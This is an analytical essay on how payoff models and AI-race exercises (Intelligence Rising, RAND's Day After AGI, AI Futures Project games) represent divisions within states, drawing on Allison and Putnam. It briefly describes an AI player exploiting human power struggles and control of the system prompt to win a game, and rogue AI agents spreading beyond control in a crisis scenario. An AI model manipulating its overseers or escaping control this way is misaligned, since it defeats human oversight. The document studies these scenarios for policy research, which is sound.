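# Bureaucratic friction and domestic politics in simulated state decisions on advanced AI

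## Why split a state into several players

Much of the writing on competition over advanced AI treats states as the actors. The United States and China race, hold back, sign an agreement or break one. Researchers mainly study these choices with payoff models and exercises. A payoff model is a game-theory model that gives each player a value for every combination of choices. An exercise, also called a tabletop exercise or strategy game, is a facilitated role-play in which people make decisions for states, agencies or companies in a scenario. In both, the designer must decide who counts as a player. The designer can treat a state as a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with one consistent ranking of outcomes, or divide it among those who share its decisions in practice, such as a leader, a security agency, a regulator and the companies that build the technology. Whether dividing a state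 improves understanding of what states do abroad is disputed.

### A table with two states

The simplest payoff model of an AI race has two players with two options each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, print one to illustrate a view they reject, namely that a powerful state should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals do. By AGI they mean AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. With the United States and China in place of their two unnamed agents, and the American value first in each cell, the table looks like this:

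| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains its AI development, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and China faces the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that only the order of the payoffs matters.

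The game changes if states rank the outcomes differently. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would carry such risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home that each state would prefer to hold back, provided the other does too. In the paper's payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This game has two stable outcomes, restraint by both or a race by both, and the difficulty is getting each state to trust that the other will hold back.

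What moves two states from one game to the other? Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, give a formula. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects risk mitigation. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*, which stands for catastrophic risk. A country at the baseline pace still has some chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating is the better choice regardless of what the rival does when

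(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When *c* is the larger side, mutual restraint also becomes stable. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that the left side equals 2. If both countries keep to the baseline pace, each can expect 6. A country that abandons that pace while the other keeps to it can expect 8 − *c*. If *c* = 1, it gains by doing so, because it can expect 7 instead of 6. If *c* = 3, it loses, because it can expect only 5.

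All of these models assume that a state has one ranking of outcomes, chooses instantly, and carries out its choice in full. Katzke and Futerman, for instance, treat states as rational agents with utility functions. Abraham and colleagues have the two countries decide once and at the same moment. In a longer version, the countries can choose again in each round until AGI arrives, but every choice takes effect within its round. Abraham and colleagues also leave aside the tactics of individual firms and assume that governments set priorities and companies follow.

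The modellers acknowledge that they are simplifying. Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations that government decisions are complex and depend on more than simple payoffs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between racing and a moratorium, but they write that countless smaller games go on inside each nation. They give the example of an American ruling party that may prefer short-term policies at odds with the country's long-term interest because it wants to keep the presidency in a four-year election cycle.

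### The same table with a divided United States

In the following hypothetical cases, four players represent the United States: a president, a security agency, a regulator and an AI company. China remains a single player for now. The cases use the formula above where it helps.

First, the offices can disagree about the choice itself. Suppose the agency and the regulator differ only on the cost of a catastrophe, which the agency puts at 1 and the regulator at 3. The agency then sees a prisoner's dilemma and wants to accelerate regardless of what China does, while the regulator sees a game in which mutual restraint can hold. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, but the table can hold only one American ranking, and the modeller can't determine from it whose ranking to enter. The problem is harder because, as Roussel and colleagues note, players act on the cost they perceive, and perceptions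 may well differ between offices. Disputes of this kind are the starting point for the theory of bureaucratic politics, which holds that government decisions result from bargaining among officials whose positions reflect their offices.

If the president sides with the regulator, the regulator still has to draft a rule and the company has to comply with it, so the laboratories might carry on at the old pace for, say, a year. In the table, the United States is restraining its AI development, but an observer in Beijing sees it racing. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger" strategy, under which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If China plays this strategy and mistakes the delay for a breach, slow rule-making in Washington sets off a permanent race that neither leader chose.

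One player may also be able to veto a policy the others want. For example, restraint might require inspectors in data centres where the security agency does classified work, and the law might give the agency a say over access. If the agency refuses, the old policy stays in force even though the president and the regulator both want the new one.

The company also has its own interests. Its closest rival may be another American firm, and then being second at home hurts it as much as being second to China. It may promise to comply and continue in secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from its exercise, in which a technology company signs a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research is complete, then secretly advances it anyway. Partial compliance is just as awkward to simulate. In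 the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state either pauses completely or races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A country whose companies obey unevenly would fall somewhere in between, at a level of risk that no player chose.

Finally, the president may sign an agreement with China but fail to get it approved. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Katzke and Futerman's solution to the trust problem is a credible conditional commitment, in which one side binds itself to restraint if the other does the same. A president who cannot count on the Senate cannot make that commitment credibly. Political scientists use the term "two-level game" for a negotiation that has to satisfy both the foreign partner and groups at home. To represent one, the designer needs a fifth American player for the legislature, or a rule for deciding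 whether the legislature agrees.

Internal friction means disputes, delays, leaks, vetoes and uneven execution among the parts of one state. It can hinder racing as well as favour it. A president who wants to accelerate may face a regulator who withholds a licence, or a company whose engineers refuse the work. A private company is not legally part of the state, but it is treated as part of the state in the two-by-two table because "the United States races" refers mostly to the company's work.

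Game theory can also represent a divided state by adding players and moves to a payoff model, but the model grows quickly. If each player has two options, a table with an undivided United States and an undivided China has four cells. Splitting the United States into four players raises the total to 32. Splitting China in the same way raises it to 256, and the modeller must supply eight values for each cell. Roussel and colleagues caution that added complexity can make a model more opaque and less widely applicable. Designers of exercises avoid this problem by giving the roles to people, who work out the consequences among themselves.

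### Exercises, role briefs and facilitators

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game of four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The players negotiate, commit to some actions in public and others in private, and then hear how the world has changed. In one early game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. A later design has eight roles: a president and a defence chief for each of the two governments, and a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory for each of two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. A president and a defence chief can disagree only in the later design. The game grew into *Intelligence Rising*, which usually has four teams of government leaders and company executives and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

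A role brief tells a player in writing which office they hold and what its goals, powers and limits are. Avin and colleagues used organisation sheets and character sheets for this. A brief can be strict or loose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises at RAND in which ten to 16 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council in a crisis that began with a massive cyberattack. The organisers asked for "light roleplay", in which participants were to represent the interests of their assigned position without being bound to them. The participants then recommended a course of action to a president who was not in the room. This format can bring out a dispute among departments, but nobody has to carry out the decision, so players have little chance to see poor execution. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine AGI crisis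 scenarios in a single year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours.

Designers divide a state into roles in different ways. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes senior officials playing members of a Cabinet. In *No Man's Land*, a game from the investment firm Lux Capital, the eight players hold leading positions in American AI companies, politics and defence. The choice of roles can affect players' judgments. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were acting out.

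The facilitator runs the exercise and decides what the players' actions lead to. In a Paris game described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had risen, a consequence no player had chosen. Facilitators may use dice or a random number generator, but someone still has to decide which events are possible and how likely they are. Facilitators also decide the outcomes of events inside a state, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* differed somewhat in how they resolved actions such as the nationalisation of a company. A government's control over its companies in such an exercise therefore depends partly on who is running the session.

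### Three claims and three positions

People who say that domestic politics "matters" in these exercises may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

Notes and recollections from the sessions can support the claim that friction appears in exercises. After 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that government policy was slow and mostly reactive, and that elections disrupted the long-term strategy of the United States.

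Friction may not change the outcome, because players can quarrel for four hours and still finish where a united team would have. Testing whether it does would require running the same scenario with comparable players, sometimes with the United States as a single team and sometimes with it divided, and comparing the endings. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race in his game is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. His long experience gives weight to this claim about outcomes, but experience with one game design cannot show what would have happened under another.

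The most ambitious claim is that real governments behave as the players do. Testing it requires records of what governments decided, how long they took and who obeyed. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's place. This supports role-play as a forecasting method, but it doesn't show whether dividing a state into more roles improves the forecast. A simulation can also understate friction as well as overstate it, since a real government may contain a good deal of friction that doesn't appear in a two-hour session.

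Three positions follow from different answers to these questions:

- Internal bargaining changes what states do, so anyone who models a state as a single player will misjudge some of its conduct abroad.
- One player per state is enough, because on the decisions that count the parts of a state end up acting closely enough together.
- The exercises produce the friction themselves, which makes it a design artifact: a result of the roles, the rules or the facilitator and not of the situation that the exercise is meant to represent.

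## How AI exercises represent domestic politics, and what happened in them

Choosing between these positions depends on what the players in each exercise could do. Players in the roles of a president and a company can produce a dispute themselves, whereas players who hear about the dispute from a facilitator's script only respond to it.

### Players, rules and events

Domestic politics can enter an exercise as separate players, as rules, or as events the facilitator introduces. An exercise might involve, for example, a US government that wants to nationalise an AI company close to a breakthrough.

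In a split-state exercise, players hold different offices or interests within the same state, so one of them can play the company. That player might refuse, ask for a military contract in return, or agree and carry on in secret. Nobody knows beforehand whether there will be a dispute, and the result is informative even if the company gives way at once. This format takes more people and time than using rules or events, and the quality of its results depends on how well the players understand the people they portray.

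In a single-team exercise, one person or one team with shared goals plays each state, so no player has a reason to speak for the company. The designer can use a rule to represent the company's resistance. One common rule is a check, which an action must pass before it takes effect. It is usually a dice roll adjusted for the team's strength. If the takeover must pass one check for Congress and another for the courts, with a 60 per cent chance of passing each, it goes ahead 36 per cent of the time. Rules can also represent limited attention by restricting how many actions a government can take. A government with two actions per turn that uses one to try to win the next election has one left for everything else. Using the same rules in every session makes sessions easier to compare, but the number of blocked takeovers then depends partly on the odds the designer chose.

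The facilitator can also announce that a judge has blocked the takeover or that someone has leaked the plan. Such events may be written into the scenario or improvised, and the players have to deal with something they did not cause. Events are useful in short sessions, where there is no time to play out a court case or an election campaign.

### The teams and rules of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* uses a combination of players, rules and events to represent domestic politics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues review 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling almost 200 hours. Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Outside conferences, most games had eight to 12 players, with two or three on a team. Members of a government team may hold different offices,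 such as president and defence chief in the eight-role design of 2020, but they share one set of victory conditions. The US government is therefore close to a unitary actor, although the United States as a whole is divided between the government and its companies.

Each turn represents two years. Teams choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves them all together. Players describe their policies in their own words and allocate research effort across a technology tree, a chart showing which advances are prerequisites for others. Radically transformative AI is at the top of the tree, and the designers compare its effect on society with that of farming or the steam engine. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. The 2019 tabletop version allowed each team only two policy actions per turn, so teams had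 to prioritize.

Every second turn, the facilitator rolls dice to decide the US presidential election, taking into account conditions in the game such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference or the state of the economy. If power changes hands, the US team has to play the new president. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may demand an internal stability check, which represents opposition in Congress, or set the government's soft power against the company's, which represents a lawsuit. Companies with more soft power are harder to take over.

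The designers tried other teams in the early, free-form games. Teams that neither developed advanced AI nor had the authority to govern it found few useful actions and seldom affected the outcome much, which helps explain why the game has so few teams. But a legislature or regulator does have that authority, so these trials don't show what either would add.

### Washington, Beijing and their companies

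US companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies broke their commitments to theirs. US government teams spent the early turns trying to persuade American companies to join forces, and they often had to offer something in return, such as favourable regulation. The two sides regularly bargained over autonomous weapons. The government team would ask a company to develop them, and the company's players would argue among themselves and sometimes refuse. In quite a few games they agreed in exchange for resources or friendlier policy, and many times they then did the work in secret.

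The companies' players also spent a fair amount of time telling both their own government and the rival one how important AI and AI safety were. An exercise with only one player per state cannot represent a company in California lobbying Beijing. The companies tended to neglect safety research until late in the game, or tried to get governments to pay for it.

Towards the end of the games, governments often tried to take control of AI companies. Complete nationalisation was uncommon in the United States, where public-private partnerships were more usual. These partnerships often let the company decide how to deploy the most advanced system, while the state stood ready to defend it by force. US teams very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as a way for federal agencies to take control of firms critical to national security. The researchers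 think companies escape it because of the soft and economic power they have gained by then. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to keep the leader from reaching radically transformative AI. An American company, rather than the president, could therefore make the decision most likely to provoke China.

On the Chinese side, by contrast, the government and company teams spent most of their turns around the same table and planned together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. Players found complete nationalisation acceptable in China, and in one example the takeover of Baidu gave China a decisive advantage in cyber power. The facilitators also recall that the Chinese government was more consistent and predictable than the American one in reducing catastrophic risk.

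The Chinese teams' behaviour is good evidence that players can leave a division unused, but weaker evidence about China. Eight games were fully remote. Of the other 35, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China. Many of the players, most of them American or European, were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, and they may have been acting out a common Western picture of how Chinese firms behave.

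The divisions also changed during play. In the middle turns, players tended to create joint organisations, such as an industry body for AI safety, and by the end teams sometimes merged. A game that began with the United States split between teams could end with something close to a single American player.

### Elections, late policy and broken agreements

Dice determined who became president, and the players decided how the result affected their play. Before an election, US teams sometimes used their actions solely to improve their party's chances. After a change of party, they often abandoned the previous strategy. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive to trust and agreements with other states, and tended to end badly for the world. US teams' decisions about how much freedom to give companies also often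 followed party lines.

How much a new president disrupted a game typically depended on how the players portrayed that president, and even US citizens were not adept at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Many games also drew on groups already interested in AI strategy and AI risk, and those groups' expectations of a Republican administration may explain part of the pattern. AI was rarely the top concern of voters in the games. It became the decisive issue in a presidential election in only a small number of games, and only at the end.

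Government teams were also slow. While companies were pursuing radically transformative AI or large-scale job automation, some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. Sometimes a team took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. Global stability, a score that starts at 7 out of 10, could drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. But the facilitator resolves a policy in the same turn the team chooses it, and no player can delay it inside a ministry. The delay came largely from what the players chose to work on, which looks more like inattention than conflict between departments. The designers had also built the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that did not act early.

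Treaties gave the companies another chance to act independently. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then privately ask each party, including companies, whether it would comply or defect. Defection was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity defected. No team delayed radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game.

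These findings all come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. A fourth author, who had not run the games, led a session in which the three wrote their answers on virtual sticky notes and grouped them. They had forms for 17 of the 43 games, and client reports for about a quarter, to refresh their memories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the resulting bias. They report that American companies deceived their government "much more frequently" than Chinese ones did, but give no count. The players were better informed than most, since at least 39 games included some people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

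### RAND's simulated Principals Committee

RAND's Day After AGI series represents the divisions of a state in a single meeting. Its two-hour exercises simulate the Principals Committee, made up of the cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. After an expert briefing on the crisis, the participants discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Some groups speak from their own experience instead of playing council members.

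The players have the roles of a split-state exercise, but their task encourages agreement because they must give the president a single joint recommendation. The light role-play described earlier also encourages agreement, because a participant playing the Treasury is free to depart from the Treasury's interests.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of an exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the others were analysts. The fourth run had 11 people with government careers and no analysts, while the third had one person with a government career and 11 analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week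 later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's digital systems.

Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. Those who considered a Chinese attack regarded it as an act of war that called for a forceful response and measures to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might call for a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. Participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive.

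The dispute over the attacker could still reflect bureaucratic politics if, for example, players in defence posts blamed China while those in diplomatic posts suspected someone else. Smith and colleagues do not record views by office, so readers cannot tell whether a player's office influenced what they argued. Their notetakers tracked the key issues, the capabilities that participants wished they had, and the plans they thought the government should prepare.

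Participants did discuss domestic obstacles. In all four runs, they wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. It would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad, and would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the AI was doing. In two runs, participants also considered precautions that could be taken before such a crisis, and raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into many products.

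Two groups also split over the public's role. Some participants wanted a kind of civil defence, in which citizens might even destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck systems needed to end the crisis. Both groups agreed on the need for clear public messages but not on what to ask of the public. Nobody in these runs played a company, a judge or an ordinary citizen, so participants were predicting domestic resistance without facing it from other players.

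*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario closer to the race in the payoff models. Participants learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

Participants again divided according to their beliefs. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended steps to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. This split resembles the hypothetical dispute between the agency and the regulator in the previous section, but in their key findings Predd and colleagues link the two camps to judgments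 about AGI, not to offices.

Participants discussed government procedure as something to get around. Those who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues note would require bypassing the US government's traditional processes. Girven likewise lists the ability to act quickly among the themes of the six runs. Participants also often favoured relaxing energy regulations, and they identified opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. In a real administration, a regulator or agency would probably have to approve such steps, and none of the runs could test whether it would.

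*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. The main findings present that trade-off as a problem for the group as a whole, although health, trade and security departments could be expected to differ on it. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which does not obviously favour any one department's view.

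### Cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The 2026 exercises in Europe applied RAND's method to cabinet government, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of the three sessions. RAND Europe developed the programme with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals exploit a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competing model appears with equivalent capabilities, few safeguards and open weights. Anyone can download and run this model, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer is then of little use.

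The scenario builds in a conflict of interest. To act against the developer, the cabinet would have to admit a failure of governance and accept the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset. It also had no reliable way to evaluate the model and depended on what the developer chose to share. These conditions put the company in a strong position, even though all the players were cabinet members. The officials saw public funding and procurement as possible leverage for getting more information.

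The officials also lost time debating what they were facing, because governments had no agreed threshold at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. RAND does not say in its main findings which ministers disagreed or how long the debates lasted. A single decision-maker who could not tell whether the attacks amounted to a crisis would probably hesitate too, so the delay alone is poor evidence of friction between ministries.

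### Two variants from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting organisation, makes the US President and the Chief of Staff separate players in its exercises. Other players represent AI companies, people who work on AI safety, China and Europe. One player acts for the AI systems and draws their goals from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals.

A participant in two variants of the game has described their outcomes. In "Plan A", the US executive is far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expect in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one. It regards both existential risk and American dominance in AI as unacceptable, while the other human players behave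 roughly as the participants expect them to. The AI systems won this game easily.

The participant attributes the difference to leverage. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If talks failed in Plan A, the United States could still win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal against the United States. In Optimal China, China could lead on safety and put everything into closing the gap in computing power, but it still had nothing to offer an American government and company that did not care about a takeover. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Another participant thought China might have done better if it had pushed harder for an early deal.

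These outcomes bear on domestic politics only indirectly, because the role briefs set in advance which government would be worried and competent. In reality, domestic politics would have to produce such a government, and the exercise doesn't simulate that process. Each variant was also played only once, so nobody can separate the effect of the briefs from that of the players' choices or the goals the AI player happened to draw.

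Optimal China did include a dispute inside the United States, a power struggle at an American AI company. Who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI model receives from its operator, became important. Obeying that prompt was one of the AI systems' priorities, so whoever wrote it gained power over them. The AI player used conflicts among the humans to advance the systems' goals, so a divided state was easier for the systems to manipulate. The participant mentions no dispute between the President and the Chief of Staff, so the account provides no evidence about the effect of separating the two roles.

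### Which exercises measured friction

To measure internal friction, organisers would have to record for each run who disagreed with whom, how long decisions took and whether anyone carried them out. None of the results above include such a record. *Intelligence Rising* comes closest, because its facilitators compared many games and treat secretive companies and disruptive elections as findings in their own right. The notes on the Robot Insurgency runs describe disagreements, but not the offices of the people who disagreed. The main findings from Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the European sessions do no more than mention domestic tensions or obstacles, and the account of the AI Futures games comes from a player.

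| Exercise | Runs and players | Who plays the state | How domestic politics enters | Friction or disagreement reported | Measured or mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | 43 games, usually 8–12 players | One team of two or three per government, with companies as separate teams | Players, rules for elections and takeovers, facilitator's events | US companies' secret work, breaks in strategy after elections, late policy | Recurring pattern from facilitators' recollections, no counts |
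| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | 4 runs, 50 players | Members of the US Principals Committee | Players in loosely held offices | Disputes over the attacker and the public's role | Notes on disagreements, none by office |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | 6 runs | US national security advisers | Players, plus a company's request in the scenario | Dispute over racing or an understanding with China, normal procedure too slow for some options | Mentioned |
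| Viral Uplift (RAND) | 10 exercises, 119 players | US national security advisers | Players | Tension between security and scientific and commercial progress | Mentioned |
| European cabinet exercises (RAND) | 3 sessions, 15–20 officials each | Cabinet members | Players, plus the government's earlier support for the developer | Cost of acting against the developer, time lost over whether there was a crisis | Mentioned |
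| AI Futures Project | 2 games in one participant's account | President and Chief of Staff as separate players, with companies | Players and their role briefs | Power struggle inside a US AI company | Mentioned |

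## The case that internal bargaining changes what states do

Political scientists developed the theories behind this view from the decisions of real governments, before anyone had modeled an AI race. Graham Allison was mainly interested in how one government arrives at an action. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), he asked why the United States blockaded Cuba in 1962, and he expanded his answer into the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971. Robert Putnam focused on how divided governments reach an agreement. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), he asked how the leaders of the big industrial democracies struck a bargain in Bonn in 1978 when each faced strong opposition at home.

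### Three explanations of one blockade

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Eight days later, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of military shipments to the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, which it did. Allison gives three explanations for the choice of a blockade, each using a different model of government.

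He compares the models to ways of interpreting a chess game when only the moves are visible. Most observers would assume that one person is playing to win. After several games, an observer might suspect that separate organisations each control some of the pieces and move them by routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move. If they bargain, a rook might make a move that costs its own side a knight because it makes the rook the king's main guardian.

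Model I treats the state as a single actor, as the payoff tables do. The analyst reasons backwards from an act to a goal that would make it sensible. In the Cuban missile crisis, doing nothing would have left the Soviet Union with a large military gain and made American warnings worthless. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the missiles. A secret offer to Fidel Castro would have been useless because Soviet troops controlled the sites. An invasion would have sent American soldiers against 20,000 Soviets, and an air strike would have killed Russians and perhaps provoked an attack on Berlin or Turkey. The blockade showed resolve without killing anyone, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and meant that any clash would take place in the Caribbean, where the United States was far stronger.

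Allison objects to this account because an imaginative analyst can find a rationale for almost anything a government does. If Kennedy had bombed the missile sites, someone could have explained just as persuasively why bombing was the best choice.

In Model II, the government is a loose collection of large organisations. Each has standard procedures and a limited set of rehearsed programmes, and leaders mostly choose among things their organisations already know how to do. The best forecast of what an organisation will do tomorrow is therefore what it is doing today. Allison uses this model to explain details that Model I does not.

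One is the date of the discovery. On 4 October, the committee in charge of spy flights decided to send a plane over western Cuba, but the successful flight did not take place until ten days later. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, such as drones, while the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly. They settled on training Air Force pilots to fly the CIA's planes.

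The air strike is another example. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" strike that would hit only the missiles. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties, including raids on airports and storage depots. American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as mobile, which seemed to call for extensive bombing. During the second week of the crisis, a closer look showed that moving one took six days, and planners added a surgical strike to the options. By then, Kennedy had announced the blockade.

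The Navy may also have carried out the blockade in its own way. Kennedy ordered it to intercept ships closer to Cuba so that Khrushchev would have more time to think, and according to published accounts, the Navy obeyed. Allison compared the reported position of the first ship the Navy boarded with the original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, and concluded that the destroyers had probably not moved. He acknowledges that this part of his account is somewhat speculative.

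In Allison's Model III, bureaucratic politics, officials bargain with one another, and the result may be something none of them intended. An official's position affects what he sees as the problem, what he wants done and how much influence he has. Allison sums this up with the aphorism "where you stand depends on where you sit", although he also allows for personality, friendships and old commitments.

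The bargaining over Cuba began before anyone had seen the missiles. Republicans were attacking Kennedy for weakness on Cuba as congressional elections approached. He had replied that there were no offensive missiles there and promised to act if any appeared, so he could hardly do nothing once photographs showed them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued at first that the missiles made little strategic difference, but turned to the blockade as a fallback when he realised that the president wanted a strong response. The president's brother Robert compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel, joined them, and by Wednesday evening the advisers the president trusted most had formed a coalition against the strike.

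Allison thinks Kennedy also hesitated because of who supported the strike, including the military chiefs and the head of the CIA. The Air Force's mistaken estimate then helped the blockade's supporters make their case. Allison thinks these factors came together by luck, and that the United States might have bombed Cuba if any one of them had been missing. Robert Kennedy later said that if any one of six of the 14 people involved had been president, the world might have been blown up.

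If this is right, internal bargaining affected the most important decision, not only the details. But the story also shows how hard it is to predict an official's position from his office. The defence secretary opposed the air strike, while Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, supported it. Someone writing role briefs from their job titles would probably have given each man the other's view. Allison can explain both positions by adding personality and circumstance to his model, but each addition makes the model less useful for forecasting.

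Allison described his three models as meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Bendor and Hammond (1992) went further, concluding in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that all three need substantial reformulation.

### Allison on surrender and arms control

Allison also applied the models to questions whose answers were still unknown, such as when a country that is losing a war surrenders. An analyst using Model I expects surrender when the costs of fighting exceed the benefits. In the five cases Allison examined, every government held on past that point. He reasoned that military organisations give their leaders distorted reports, and that people who have built careers on a war rarely conclude that it has failed. Surrender is therefore likely to follow a shift of power from the war's supporters to officials who already thought it was futile. Five cases are few, but they suggest that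 the unitary model regularly predicts changes of policy too early.

If the same thing happens with AI, a government might keep racing after racing has stopped serving its interests. According to the formula in the first section, that point comes when the shared harm from a catastrophe exceeds the expected gain from accelerating. The officials who estimate that harm may also run the programme.

The other question was whether the superpowers would agree to stop deploying missiles that shoot down other missiles. Allison doubted they would, though many analysts expected an agreement because it seemed to be in both sides' interest. An agreement would have forced the Soviet Union to dismantle much of the organisation that ran its air defences, and he expected that organisation to resist. He also thought a deal would be easier to negotiate and would last longer if it did not cut deeply into any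 major player's power.

The two governments did sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. It allowed each side two sites, and the Soviet Union kept the system around Moscow. Allison was too pessimistic about the chances of a treaty, but its terms fit his second point well, since the Soviet organisation survived. By the same reasoning, a military AI programme should resist inspections less than it would resist closure.

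### Two tables in Bonn

Putnam thought this kind of work had shown that bureaucratic interests matter but had not explained how one country's internal politics connects with another's. He describes the two-level game as played at two tables, with foreign leaders at one and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers at the other. A move that makes sense at the first table may be disastrous at the second.

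At the Bonn summit, Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for. Treating each country as a unitary actor would hide this and make the deal look like a plain exchange of concessions.

Some German officials favoured a stimulus but had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry and the central bank. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and let the other leaders push him into a policy he privately favoured. In Japan, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure against the finance ministry. American negotiators occasionally asked foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. The summit strengthened these minority factions, and nearly every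 part of the agreement took effect.

Putnam argues that the policies would very probably have failed without the summit, and that the summit would have failed without the divisions at home. He concedes that the first claim is hard to establish. If he is right, a model with one player per country would leave out the reason for the agreement.

### An invented negotiation over inspections

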